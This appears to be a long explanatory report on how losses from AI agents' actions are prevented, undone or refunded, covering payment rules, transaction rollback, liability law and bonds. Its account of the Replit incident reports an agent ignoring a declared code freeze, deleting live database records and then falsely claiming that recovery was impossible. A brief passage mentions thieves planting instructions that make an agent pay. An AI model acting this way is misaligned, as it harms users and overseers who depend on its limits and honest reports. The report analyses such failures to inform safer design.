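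The EU's 2015 payment services directive complicates advance permission because its authentication rule was designed for people who press "pay" themselves. The directive requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means the payer must prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a phone they possess and a fingerprint. The authentication must also apply to a specific amount and payee, a requirement known as dynamic linking. If either changes afterwards, the authentication is no longer valid.

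AP2's procedure for a user who is present fits this rule well, because the user approves a finished checkout that states the amount and the payee. An open mandate fits badly because when the user authenticates to sign it, the charge could still be anything up to $100 and the payee could be any of several shops. AP2's glossary defines dynamic linking, but the specification doesn't explain how an open mandate would satisfy it. A cautious European bank could insist that the user approve again once the agent has found the shoes, which would make the mandate little more than a price alert followed by a request for approval.

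For small online purchases, EU rules already combine a cap on each payment with a cumulative cap. The EU's technical standards let a bank skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

For subscriptions, the customer authenticates once, when giving a merchant permission to charge the card, and the merchant initiates later payments without further authentication. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a Payment Services Regulation would write this arrangement into law, but it has no category for AI agents. It distinguishes payments initiated by the payer from those initiated by the payee, and a shopping agent acts for the payer. The exemption for merchants' charges would therefore help only if the shop held the mandate and took the payment when its price fell.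 An agent comparing prices across several shops would still need the customer to authenticate the amount and the payee it chose.

### A record without a remedy

If an agent buys the wrong shoes, these protocols prove what the user authorized, but they don't oblige anyone to put the mistake right. AP2 explicitly leaves dispute resolution outside its scope, along with rules on how long to keep the evidence and how to retrieve it.

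Retrieval matters because AP2 splits the evidence between two mandates that come from different companies. The wallet, the network and the payment processor can supply the payment mandate, but the checkout mandate, which identifies the goods, has to come from the agent or the merchant. A bank judging a complaint about the wrong item therefore needs a document from one of the two companies most likely to be at fault. AP2's designers acknowledge that automatic retrieval would be very useful, but the current version doesn't provide it.

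The record can also hurt the user. If a customer says they never agreed to a women's 9, the shop can produce a signed mandate containing that exact product code. Without the record, the customer could plausibly dispute the purchase on those grounds.

The first of the designers' two replies is that even if an agent chooses badly, enforcing the limits keeps the worst-case damage "strictly bounded". For money this is largely right. If the wallet also blocks duplicate purchases, a user who authorized one purchase under $100 can't be charged more than that. But the limit doesn't compensate the user for a loss, and it covers only the price, not other harm, such as a runner not having the shoes she needed for a race on Saturday.

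Their second reply is that payment networks should decide who is liable, and that AP2 gives them the evidence to do it. A network can compare the signed mandate with the disputed purchase. This is a reasonable division of labour, since AP2 is meant to work with cards, bank transfers and digital currencies, which have different refund rules. It also means two users who signed identical mandates and received the same wrong shoes may be treated differently because they paid in different ways.

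American Express goes further and links the record to its planned protection against agents' errors. That protection may exclude claims where the intent the customer authenticated was subjective (the company's examples are "best" and "really nice"). The signed record would support the user's claim if the agent had bought boots, but if the authenticated conditions contained the code for the women's 9, the claim would probably fail because of that record and the user would have to rely on the shop's return policy.

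## Undoing what the agent did

If neither approval nor a mandate prevents a bad action, the best remedy is usually to undo it, because that reduces the loss itself. Database engineers worked out how to reverse failed operations decades before AI agents existed, and systems that roll back agents' work borrow heavily from their methods.

### What a computer can take back

A bank transfer subtracts money from one account and adds it to another. If the computer crashes between the two changes, the money disappears. Databases prevent this by grouping the changes into a transaction, which takes effect either as a whole ("commits") or not at all ("aborts").

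Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, divided the actions in a transaction into three classes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as changing a customer's record, are reversible, and the system must reverse them if the transaction aborts. Real actions, such as those of a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings, cannot be undone.

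To reverse protected actions, the system logs the old and new values of each record and works backwards through the log. Gray compares the log to the thread Theseus followed back out of the labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but did not undo his killing of the Minotaur. Real actions should wait until the transaction commits. A cash machine that follows this rule releases the notes only after everything else has succeeded.

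### Booking a trip and cancelling it

A trip involves several companies with separate databases, so no single transaction can cover it. Gray illustrated the problem with a travel agent, who can't abort a booking that an airline has already recorded and has to cancel it with a second, compensating transaction. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) generalized this method by splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga. Either all of them finish, or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

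In the usual notation, each step Ti has a compensating step Ci. A successful saga runs T1, T2, …, Tn. If the job fails after step j, the sequence becomes T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, which reverses the completed steps starting with the latest. "Compensating" here means reversing a step's work, which may not involve paying anyone.

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a weekend away. T1 books a $400 flight with free cancellation, T2 books a $300 hotel room with a $30 cancellation fee, and T3 buys a $150 concert ticket that the seller won't refund. C1 cancels the flight and C2 cancels the hotel, but there is no C3. If the hotel is full, the agent runs C1 and the user loses nothing. If the concert has sold out, the agent runs C2 and then C1, and the user loses $30. But if the agent buys the ticket first and then finds the hotel full, the user has a $150 ticket they can't return and nowhere to stay.

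The step that nobody can undo should therefore come last. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for software designers, calls the point of no return the pivot. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* advises designers to put irreversible steps after all critical checks, and the user's approval can be one of those checks. After booking the flight and the room, the agent can show the user a confirmed itinerary and a total of $850, then ask whether to buy the ticket. If the user refuses, cancelling both bookings costs $30. This works only if both can still be cancelled when the user answers.

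A failed step is not always a reason to cancel the rest. Microsoft suggests offering the customer another hotel if the first is full, and letting them decide whether to give up the flights. An agent may need the user's consent before undoing a step, because it could otherwise cancel flights the user wanted to keep.

### What a compensating step leaves behind

A compensating step seldom restores everything. The cancelled room leaves a $30 fee, and a recalled email may already have been read. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A refund that a shop has to approve fails the second condition, and an email that its recipient has read fails the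 third.

The compensating step can also fail. The hotel's website may be down when the agent tries to cancel, or it may accept the cancellation without confirming it. Microsoft recommends designing each step so that repeating it does no further harm, and alerting a person if retries fail. Gray had a similar last resort in mind, which was to send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this".

### Checking the result instead of the request

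In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for applying these ideas to AI agents. They proposed letting agents act first and having people check the results, arguing that people often find it easier to judge what an action did than to judge the code beforehand. They accepted that this doesn't suit every task, and that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. The findings on approval prompts support their argument to some extent, since many users approve commands whose effects they can't see.

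Their prototype has two ways of undoing an action. In the first, called reversal, an AI model writes a command intended to have the opposite effect. Other people can keep using the database, but the model may write the wrong command. The prototype can test the original command and its reversal on a small mock-up first, and for requests to online services it records which reversals worked, so that the model is wrong "at most once". Even one wrong command could do serious harm, for example by deleting a customer list. The second way, versioning, relies on the database's own transactions or on Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Versioning gives firmer guarantees but slows the system down.

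Whether an action is reversible can depend on preparation. An agent may be unable to restore an email it deleted from an outside mail service, but the user can get the message back if the software saved a local copy first. No such preparation can undo sending an email. For actions like this, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", which limits what the agent can reach. For example, a user could let the agent read email but not send it. The prototype also gives the agent credentials only for services relevant to the request, so a request to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, doesn't give it access to the user's bank account. Such limits would not have prevented Fowler's expensive egg purchase, because a grocery request would still have given the agent access to the grocery accounts, where the cards were saved.

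### How well rollback systems work

More recently, researchers have measured how often recovery succeeds. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe software they built that sits between an agent and its tools and handles each action according to a developer's label. Refundable bookings and database changes go ahead at once, and the software reverses them if the job fails. It holds emails and money transfers until the whole job is ready to commit, and tells the agent in the meantime that the email is queued.

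To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call in a set of simulated retail tasks a deliberately extreme 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Six alternatives, including saga-style compensation, completed between 0% and 7%. A seventh, which resumes from its last saved point, did about as well as Atomix, completing 16. With only 30 tasks, Atomix's true success rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 75%.

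The methods differed more on actions that nobody can undo. The researchers ran 500 trials in which the job failed or was called off, so an email prepared during the job should never have been sent.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
| Saving progress and resuming | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email mislabelled as reversible | 300 |
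| Atomix, with the email labelled correctly | 0 |

Compensation did badly because it starts after the email has gone, and resuming from a saved point did badly because the retry sent the message again. Two older database techniques also scored zero, but only after the researchers wrote extra code for the email tool. Waiting prevents the harm here, as Gray's rule for real actions implies, but even waiting can't fully protect a job with two irreversible steps. If a trip needs two non-refundable tickets and the second purchase fails, the user is left with the first, unless the sellers offer a way to confirm both together.

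Atomix works only if the labels are right, and people disagree about them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 agent tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 and were stricter for 67. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. One reviewer can't establish which labels are correct, but a system that stops only for irreversible actions will depend heavily on these judgements. In the draft, 115 of the 203 tools that change anything are labelled irreversible. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is far lower, presumably because it counts the actions agents take, and agents rarely use the irreversible tools.

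An agent also keeps a record of its own work. If the software restores the files but not this record, the agent may proceed as if the deleted work still existed. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both to the same checkpoint and keeps information from the failed attempt, so the agent can try something else. Someone must also choose the right checkpoint. According to *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), a technically sound snapshot can still contain a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

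These systems mostly respond to technical faults, but many of an agent's mistakes don't involve one. When Operator bought the eggs, every step worked, so Atomix on its own would have committed the purchase. Atomix allows an extra check just before the commit, and a provider could put an approval gate there. Without one, a person has to notice the mistake and start the recovery, as happened in the best-known case of an agent deleting data.

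### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose service creates software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But these were only instructions, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin also had not realised that the app used the same database for development and live data.

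After nine days of work, some of the agent's database queries returned no results, and it ran destructive commands on the live database. It deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it acknowledged running unauthorized commands and violating an instruction not to proceed without human approval, Fortune (2025) reported.

When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent replied that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of the data. Both statements were false. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, presumably because Lemkin had to start it without the agent's help.

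The feature was two months old. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), posted on 21 May by Replit's database supplier, Neon, had explained that each checkpoint now captured the database as well as the code. Neon typically kept the history for up to seven days. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had no reliable basis for its answer. If Lemkin had believed it for more than a week, the loss might have become permanent. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing more about AI's unreliability, he "would have challenged that".

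Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes within days. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation, and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund for the trouble, so the company combined undoing with compensation. SaaStr said that separating the databases addressed the main danger but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

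Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, so the same accident is much less likely. But because of this separation, users can no longer recover live data with an ordinary rollback. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves databases unchanged by default. Users can choose to include the development database, but they have to restore live data through a separate procedure.

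### When undo fails

Lemkin was fortunate that a recent copy existed. Often nobody has saved one, and whether the software saved one automatically may depend on details the agent can't see. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chrome's open-source version and Firefox restored text in plain boxes, Safari did not, and all three lost drafts in a formatted editor. Closing a tab is therefore only sometimes reversible. A cautious system would save a copy before acting and ask for approval if it couldn't. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the software held back the agent's edit whenever the backup failed.

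A snapshot can also be out of date. In the same tests, when someone else edited a file after the agent did, restoring the old snapshot always erased that person's work. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's change. It worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A similar problem occurred in a database when the agent created a table and another user added a row. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check that compared only the two states would have passed.

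Gray described a partial solution for numbers, which is to record the change instead of the old value. Suppose a shop has 100 boxes in stock, an agent wrongly adds 50, and a clerk then sells 20, leaving 130 in the database. Restoring the old value would give 100, which ignores the sale, while subtracting the agent's 50 would give the correct figure of 80. Gray noted that nobody knew how far this method would generalize, and it doesn't work for a paragraph that two people have rewritten.

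Effects that have spread to other systems are even harder to undo. If the extra 50 boxes led the shop to accept orders it couldn't fill, correcting the stock figure wouldn't fix those orders. An early proposal that Gray discusses would have tracked every later transaction that relied on bad data, so that all of them could be corrected, but the amount of tracking information grew exponentially. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, propose that providers set aside money to pay for effects that recovery doesn't undo. Their proposal excludes leaked data and downstream effects that have no upper limit.

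Finally, the agent may be able to delete the backups. Replit's agent had not in fact destroyed the earlier versions, but an agent with an administrator's password might delete them with the same kind of mistaken command that deleted the original. Gray recommended keeping recovery logs on several devices with "independent failure modes", so that one breakdown couldn't destroy them all. Two disks don't fail independently if the agent can erase both. The backups need to be in an account that the agent's credentials can't open, and a person should be able to start a restore without going through the agent.

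## Refunds: who bears the loss when an agent buys wrongly

Unlike restoring a deleted file from a backup, undoing a purchase takes the shop's cooperation. If the shop refuses, the user can only try to make someone else bear the loss. American payment law gives bank and card customers some power to do this, but its rules mainly address stolen cards, banks' mistakes and sellers who don't deliver. They are poorly suited to cases where a customer's own agent buys the wrong thing from an honest shop.

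### From complaint to settlement

In the AP2 shoe example, the user wears a men's 9, but the agent bought a women's 9 for $94 and the shop accepts no returns. If the agent paid by credit card, the user's bank (the issuer) paid the shop's bank through a card network such as Visa. A chargeback sends the money back along the same route.

| Stage | What happens | Who is out of pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The issuer pays for the shoes and bills the user | The user, who owes $94 for shoes that don't fit |
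| Complaint to the shop | The shop refuses because the sale was final | Still the user |
| Complaint to the issuer | The user disputes the charge and withholds the $94 during the investigation | The issuer, for the time being |
| Chargeback | The issuer reclaims the money, and the shop's bank takes it from the shop, usually with a fee | The shop |
| The shop's reply | The shop sends evidence that the order was valid | The user again if the evidence succeeds, otherwise the shop |
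| Claim against the provider | Whoever is left with the loss asks the agent's provider to pay | The same party, unless the provider pays |

The card network rarely bears the loss. It writes the chargeback rules and decides cases that the buyer's and shop's banks can't settle. Records such as AP2's signed mandates matter most when the shop responds to a chargeback, and in this case they would help the shop.

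Whether the dispute gets as far as a chargeback depends on how the user paid and what exactly went wrong.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E governs debit cards and other electronic payments from American consumers' bank accounts. Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. This exclusion may cover an agent that ignores its instructions, even if it seems to lack actual authority.

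A consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access and authority to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority, according to *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator.

Notifying the bank can therefore limit the user's loss. In the earlier example, an agent that restocks household supplies makes forty $50 purchases. A user who notices the problem after the tenth purchase and tells the bank that the agent no longer has authority bears the first $500 but has a strong claim to recover the other $1,500. Telling only the agent to stop would not give the user that claim.

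The commentary's examples are people, and Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. Software is neither, but this probably doesn't help the user, because the bank can reply that the user gave access to the agent's provider, which is an organization, or that the agent's payments are the user's own. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the American law firm Goodwin, treats the point as mostly settled. It says users are responsible for payments by anyone they give their credentials to, including software, unless they have told the bank that they have withdrawn access or the bank has broken its own security procedures.

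A hijacked agent is a harder case. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the card details through fraud. This seems to cover a thief who tricks an agent into revealing a card number and then spends the money. But if the thief plants an instruction that makes the agent itself pay, the thief never obtains the card details, and the bank can argue that the payment came from an agent to which the user had given access.

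Regulation E also offers little help when a shop sends the wrong item or nothing at all. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, lists the errors a bank must investigate, such as unauthorized or incorrect transfers and bookkeeping mistakes. None covers these cases, though card networks, under their own rules, let banks charge back some debit purchases for those reasons.

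Firms have even less protection when they pay by wire. Goodwin explains that if the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, has a broader test for authority. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines use of a card as unauthorized only if the person using it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives an outside party good reason to believe that someone may act for the cardholder. Whether it exists in a given case depends on state law. The official comment on people who exceed their authority is nearly the same as the one for debit cards, so the cardholder is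 liable until notifying the issuer.

Fowler had asked Operator only to search for eggs, and could argue that it had no authority to buy them. If that argument succeeded, the issuer could not charge even the $50 that Regulation Z normally allows for unauthorized use, because the rule bars issuers from imposing any liability for unauthorized internet orders made with a card number alone. But Instacart received the order from Fowler's own logged-in account with a saved card, which looks like apparent authority. Fowler also benefited by receiving the eggs.

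Credit card customers can also dispute a charge as a billing error if they did not accept the goods, or if the seller did not deliver them as agreed. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives examples: delivery of a different item or the wrong quantity, late delivery, and delivery to the wrong address. It also covers customers who refuse delivery because the goods don't match the contract, but not disputes about the quality of goods they accepted. Debit customers have no equivalent right under Regulation E, as NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020) points out in guidance for credit unions.

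| | Debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its instructions | Customer liable until they notify the bank | Customer liable until they notify the issuer |
| Shop sends the wrong goods | Not a listed error | A billing error |
| Deadline for a complaint | 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the error | The same, in writing |
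| During the investigation | Bank provisionally refunds the money if it needs more than 10 business days | Customer may withhold the disputed amount |
| Deadline for a decision | Usually 10 business days, or 45 days with a provisional refund; 90 for some payments | Two billing cycles, at most 90 days |

The user would struggle to dispute the charge for the women's 9 under the billing-error rule. The shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so the user would have to argue that "as agreed" refers to what the user wanted. That argument is weak because the CFPB's examples all concern a seller that departed from the contract. If the agent had ordered a men's 9 and the shop had sent a women's, the user would almost certainly win. The rule therefore protects users much better against the shop's mistakes than against the agent's.

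Goodwin describes a case in between. An agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could say that any sane instruction to book a trip implies a connection the passenger can catch. But the airline sold a valid ticket and can't know what the passenger told the agent.

Regulation Z also lets cardholders raise against the issuer most claims they have against the merchant. But the purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address, and the cardholder must first try to settle with the merchant. Fowler's $31.43 order would have been too small. The shoes are expensive enough, but the buyer probably has no claim against a shop that sent what the agent ordered.

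If an agent pays through an intermediary such as a wallet, the user generally keeps the billing-error right only if the card funds the whole purchase at the time of sale. A user who loads $300 into a wallet for the agent to spend over a month would lose that right, but would keep it if the wallet instead charged the card $94 for a $94 purchase.

### When software makes the contract

A user might instead argue that there was never a binding sale. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every American state except New York has enacted in some version, rules out the simplest form of this argument. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

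The Act does let people cancel some mistaken transactions. The Arizona Legislature's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual cancel the result of an error made while dealing with another person's electronic agent if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. Suppose a customer who wants one pair of shoes types 11 instead of 1, and a shop's sales bot ships eleven pairs without showing a summary. The customer can cancel if they promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return the shoes, and have not benefited from them.

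Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies this rule to shopping agents. It argues that customers can reverse an agent's purchase if the provider gave them no way to correct it, and that no disclaimer can remove this right because the Act bars the parties from changing the provision by contract. If courts accepted the argument, users would have a much stronger refund right than any in Regulation E.

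The statute's wording makes that uncertain. It covers an error "made by the individual", and in the case of the women's 9 the agent chose the wrong code. It also requires the software to be the electronic agent of another person. A shop's sales bot clearly meets that requirement, but a court might treat a shopping agent as the user's own tool because it buys on the user's behalf, even though its provider runs it. The rule fits best when the user makes the error and the agent acts on it without asking for confirmation.

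If the agent does ask, the user probably loses the right. A user who sees the cart and approves it has had a chance to correct the error, and Stanford Law School notes that this gives the provider a strong argument that the user adopted the purchase. An approval gate therefore protects the provider as well as the user, and may protect the provider more reliably, because people often approve things they haven't read.

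### The American Express promise

American Express proposes to cover some of the losses that these laws leave users to bear. Its Agent Purchase Protection would apply if a purchase deviates from the intent the cardholder authenticated. The agent must be registered, pass that intent on, and be connected to the company's developer kit. The user must first try to return the goods where possible. American Express would then cover the full transaction amount and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.

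The protection applies only to credit cards that American Express issues in the United States, and it may exclude subjective instructions. Claims are subject to review, and the company reserves the right to change the terms or suspend agents' purchases at any time.

Those terms do not yet put the protection into force, and they leave the full conditions and the list of registered agents for later. The company was still developing the specification for registering agents when it published the terms in April.

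In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, Kubinec (2026) asked the company about the cost. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, replied that agents will improve and that customers who trust them will spend more through American Express. That is a plausible reason for a card company to absorb small losses, and it could insure against larger ones. But the published terms don't specify whether American Express would reclaim the money from the merchant or the agent's provider, so it is unclear who would finally bear the loss.

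Its competitors Mastercard and Visa have been vaguer. A Mastercard spokesperson told Payments Dive in April that customers should expect the same fraud protection and dispute resolution whether a person or an agent pays. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said the company would adapt its rules as the market matures. Under existing protections, the customer is generally responsible when an agent oversteps its instructions, so Mastercard's approach would leave the user to bear the loss.

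### Banks that block agents or disclaim their mistakes

JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, is restricting agents. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited security risks when he said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or taking actions in them (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). In November the bank extended the block to purchases that agents make with a JPMorgan credit card number given to them by a customer, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026). Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

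JPMorgan's block is a property rule that gives the bank control over the payment. The payment requires the bank's consent, which the bank withholds even if the customer has approved the purchase. This prevents both right and wrong purchases, and the bank doesn't have to decide disputes about what a customer told an agent.

Other banks allow agents but leave customers to bear the losses. From 24 November, Wells Fargo's online banking terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, including the agents' mistakes. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that several of the largest American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

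California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, PYMNTS reported on 8 December in *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The banks have a good defence if their terms only restate Regulation E, under which customers bear the loss when someone they gave account access does more than they authorised. Their defence is weaker if the terms also make customers pay for losses that occur after they revoke an agent's access, or after a thief steals the card details from the agent. Federal law doesn't allow a bank to remove Regulation E's protections by contract.

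### What the provider owes

The agent's provider is often best placed to prevent the error, since it can see what the user asked for and improve the software. The payment rules barely address the provider's liability. Goodwin explains that common-law principles govern a dispute between a user and a provider, and that the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it, and what records survive.

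Contracts then limit how much the user can claim. OpenAI's consumer terms, as they stood in 2025, capped OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. That would cover the $94 shoes, so for a small purchase the cap matters less than the effort of proving that OpenAI broke its contract. If the agent booked a $3,000 holiday on the wrong dates, the same user would be left at least $2,760 short.

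Such caps are common in software contracts, and they matter even more for coding agents. A business that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 if the agent deleted its customer database. OpenAI's 2025 terms also excluded indirect losses, including lost profits and data.

Providers have reason to cap their liability. A provider that charges $20 a month can't promise to cover every purchase by millions of users, and unlimited liability would raise the subscription price for people whose agents never buy anything. But a cap based on the fee is unrelated to the harm an agent can do. A cap based on what the agent may spend would match the provider's exposure to the user's, and the provider could lower it for agents that make more mistakes.

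Merchants can sometimes protect themselves from these losses better than users can. Goodwin expects large merchants to shift the cost of authorization disputes to the agent's provider by contract, but expects smaller merchants to lack the bargaining power to do so.

Visa's rules also put some pressure on providers. A company that offers agent payments must register with the network, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. Compliance can protect the company from network fines, but not from a customer who sues because the agent exceeded its authority.

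### Direct debits: take the money first, refund on demand

Direct debits in Europe have worked on a "pay first, refund later" basis for decades. A customer authorizes a firm, such as an electricity supplier, to collect money from their bank account. The amounts can vary, and the customer doesn't approve each one.

The UK's Direct Debit Guarantee entitles customers to a full and immediate refund from their own bank if the firm or the bank makes an error, such as taking the wrong amount or collecting on the wrong date. Customers don't have to argue with the firm first, and there is no time limit on claims. The customer's bank then recovers the money under an indemnity, a promise to repay that every firm must sign before it can collect direct debits. Customers who receive a refund they weren't entitled to must repay it when the firm asks.

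In the euro area, the standard SEPA direct debit goes further by letting a consumer get a payment refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason. If the consumer never authorized the payment, they have 13 months to claim a refund.

These refunds can be so generous because someone able to pay backs the firm. A firm needs a bank to admit it to the system, and that bank may have to pay a refund if the firm can't. Banks therefore have reason to check firms before letting them collect payments, and to drop those that generate too many claims.

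The refund also does not cancel the debt. Someone who uses a month's electricity, pays €80 and then reclaims the money still owes the supplier €80. The supplier knows the customer's name and address, can send another bill, and may eventually cut off the service. This deters most abuse without requiring the bank to investigate what the customer agreed to.

Both features are less common in an agent's purchases. The provider usually signs no indemnity, and an online shop may never deal with the customer again. A shop that doesn't get its shoes back could sue for the $94, but this would rarely be worthwhile. Europe also has a legal obstacle, because the refund right covers payments that the payee initiates, and a shopping agent acts for the payer.

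A closer imitation would have providers sign the indemnity. The user's bank would refund the $94 and collect it from the provider. The provider would try to return the shoes and bear whatever it couldn't recover. The loss would fall on the company that can improve the agent, and an honest shop would keep its sale. Providers would presumably charge for this, or refuse to let agents buy from shops that don't accept returns.

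### Abuse, and what merchants object to

A customer who can get a refund on request has an incentive to ask for one after merely changing their mind. Goodwin warns merchants about buyer's remorse presented as a Regulation Z dispute. A customer who dislikes the agent's choice might claim that they did not accept the goods or that the merchant did not deliver them as agreed. Agents make this easier because they are supposed to spare the customer from deliberating before the purchase. If the claim succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, and if chargebacks become too frequent, its payment processor may penalize or drop it.

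Suppose the shop paid $74 for the shoes and sells them for $94, making $20 on each sale. If a customer keeps the shoes and wins a chargeback with a $15 fee, the shop loses $89, which is the profit on four to five sales. If one purchase in twenty ended this way, the shop would lose nearly a quarter of its profit on the other nineteen.

Merchants also have little to do with many of these errors, and they can't see how an agent interpreted its instructions. Banks usually can't either, and speakers at a November payments conference discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Merchants also complain that the one-time virtual cards Stripe uses for agents' purchases count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

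The merchants' case has limits, because shops gain sales from agents and many already include the cost of returns in their prices. A shop can also reduce disputes by making its return policy easy for software to read, so that the agent can warn the user before buying a final-sale item. Goodwin also considers having users approve the terms before each purchase. It expects this to reduce risk but make the product less attractive, since the agent would again have to stop and ask.

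The most direct protection against abuse is to make customers return the goods, as American Express plans to do where possible, so that they can't keep both the goods and the money. Requiring proof of what the user asked for does more harm to honest users. Many of the failures in Visa's trials came from misread preferences, and it is hard to prove that a purchase didn't match a request for something "comfortable" or "really nice". A company that refunds only provable errors will therefore deny refunds for many real ones.

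A provider could avoid some of that by refunding small errors without proof, up to a yearly limit for each user, and investigating only larger claims. With a $200 limit, a dishonest user could gain no more than $200 a year from each account, and someone stuck with the women's 9 would get the $94 back without proving who chose the size.

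## Escrow and bonds: money set aside before the agent acts

An agent's provider usually has no bank guaranteeing its refunds, as a firm that collects direct debits does. If someone sets money aside before the agent starts work, a user with a good claim doesn't have to rely on the provider's willingness to pay later.

### The price and the harm

Escrow and bonds cover different losses. In escrow, a neutral party holds money and releases it under agreed conditions. For an agent's work, that money is usually the user's payment for the work. A bond is the provider's own money, which it deposits beforehand and forfeits if its agent breaks a stated promise or causes a covered loss.

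*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for a simple form of escrow on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain. Suppose a firm hires an agent for $20 to remove duplicates from its customer list. The firm pays the money into escrow, the agent submits the finished work, and an evaluator chosen at the start either releases the money to the agent or returns it to the firm. Once the agent has submitted the work, the firm can't withdraw the money by itself unless it is also the evaluator, which the standard allows. If the evaluator doesn't decide before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

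If the agent deletes half the list, the evaluator returns the firm's $20, but the firm has still lost half its records. Escrow can't return more than the price, whereas a $1,000 bond could help pay to rebuild the list.

Many of these schemes rely on smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, and it can hold money and pay it out automatically (Marino and Juels, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, 2025). Usually nobody, including the contract's author, can change the code or reverse a payment afterwards.

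### Recourse: repair first, then payment

Bindschaedler and colleagues call their bond system Recourse. It sorts an agent's actions into three classes before the agent carries them out.

| Class | Examples | If the action goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Saving a new version of a file | Software undoes it, and no money changes hands |
| Compensable | Deleting too many database rows when a snapshot exists; a cloud setting that runs up a limited bill | Software repairs what it can, and the bond pays for the rest |
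| Excluded | Leaking data, irreversible transfers, physical effects | The bond pays nothing, so the action needs approval first |

A provider can't make an excluded action eligible for compensation by capping the payout in the contract. Irreversible transfers are excluded, which seems to rule out buying final-sale shoes, even though a $94 loss is easy to measure. Recourse therefore suits coding agents better than shopping agents.

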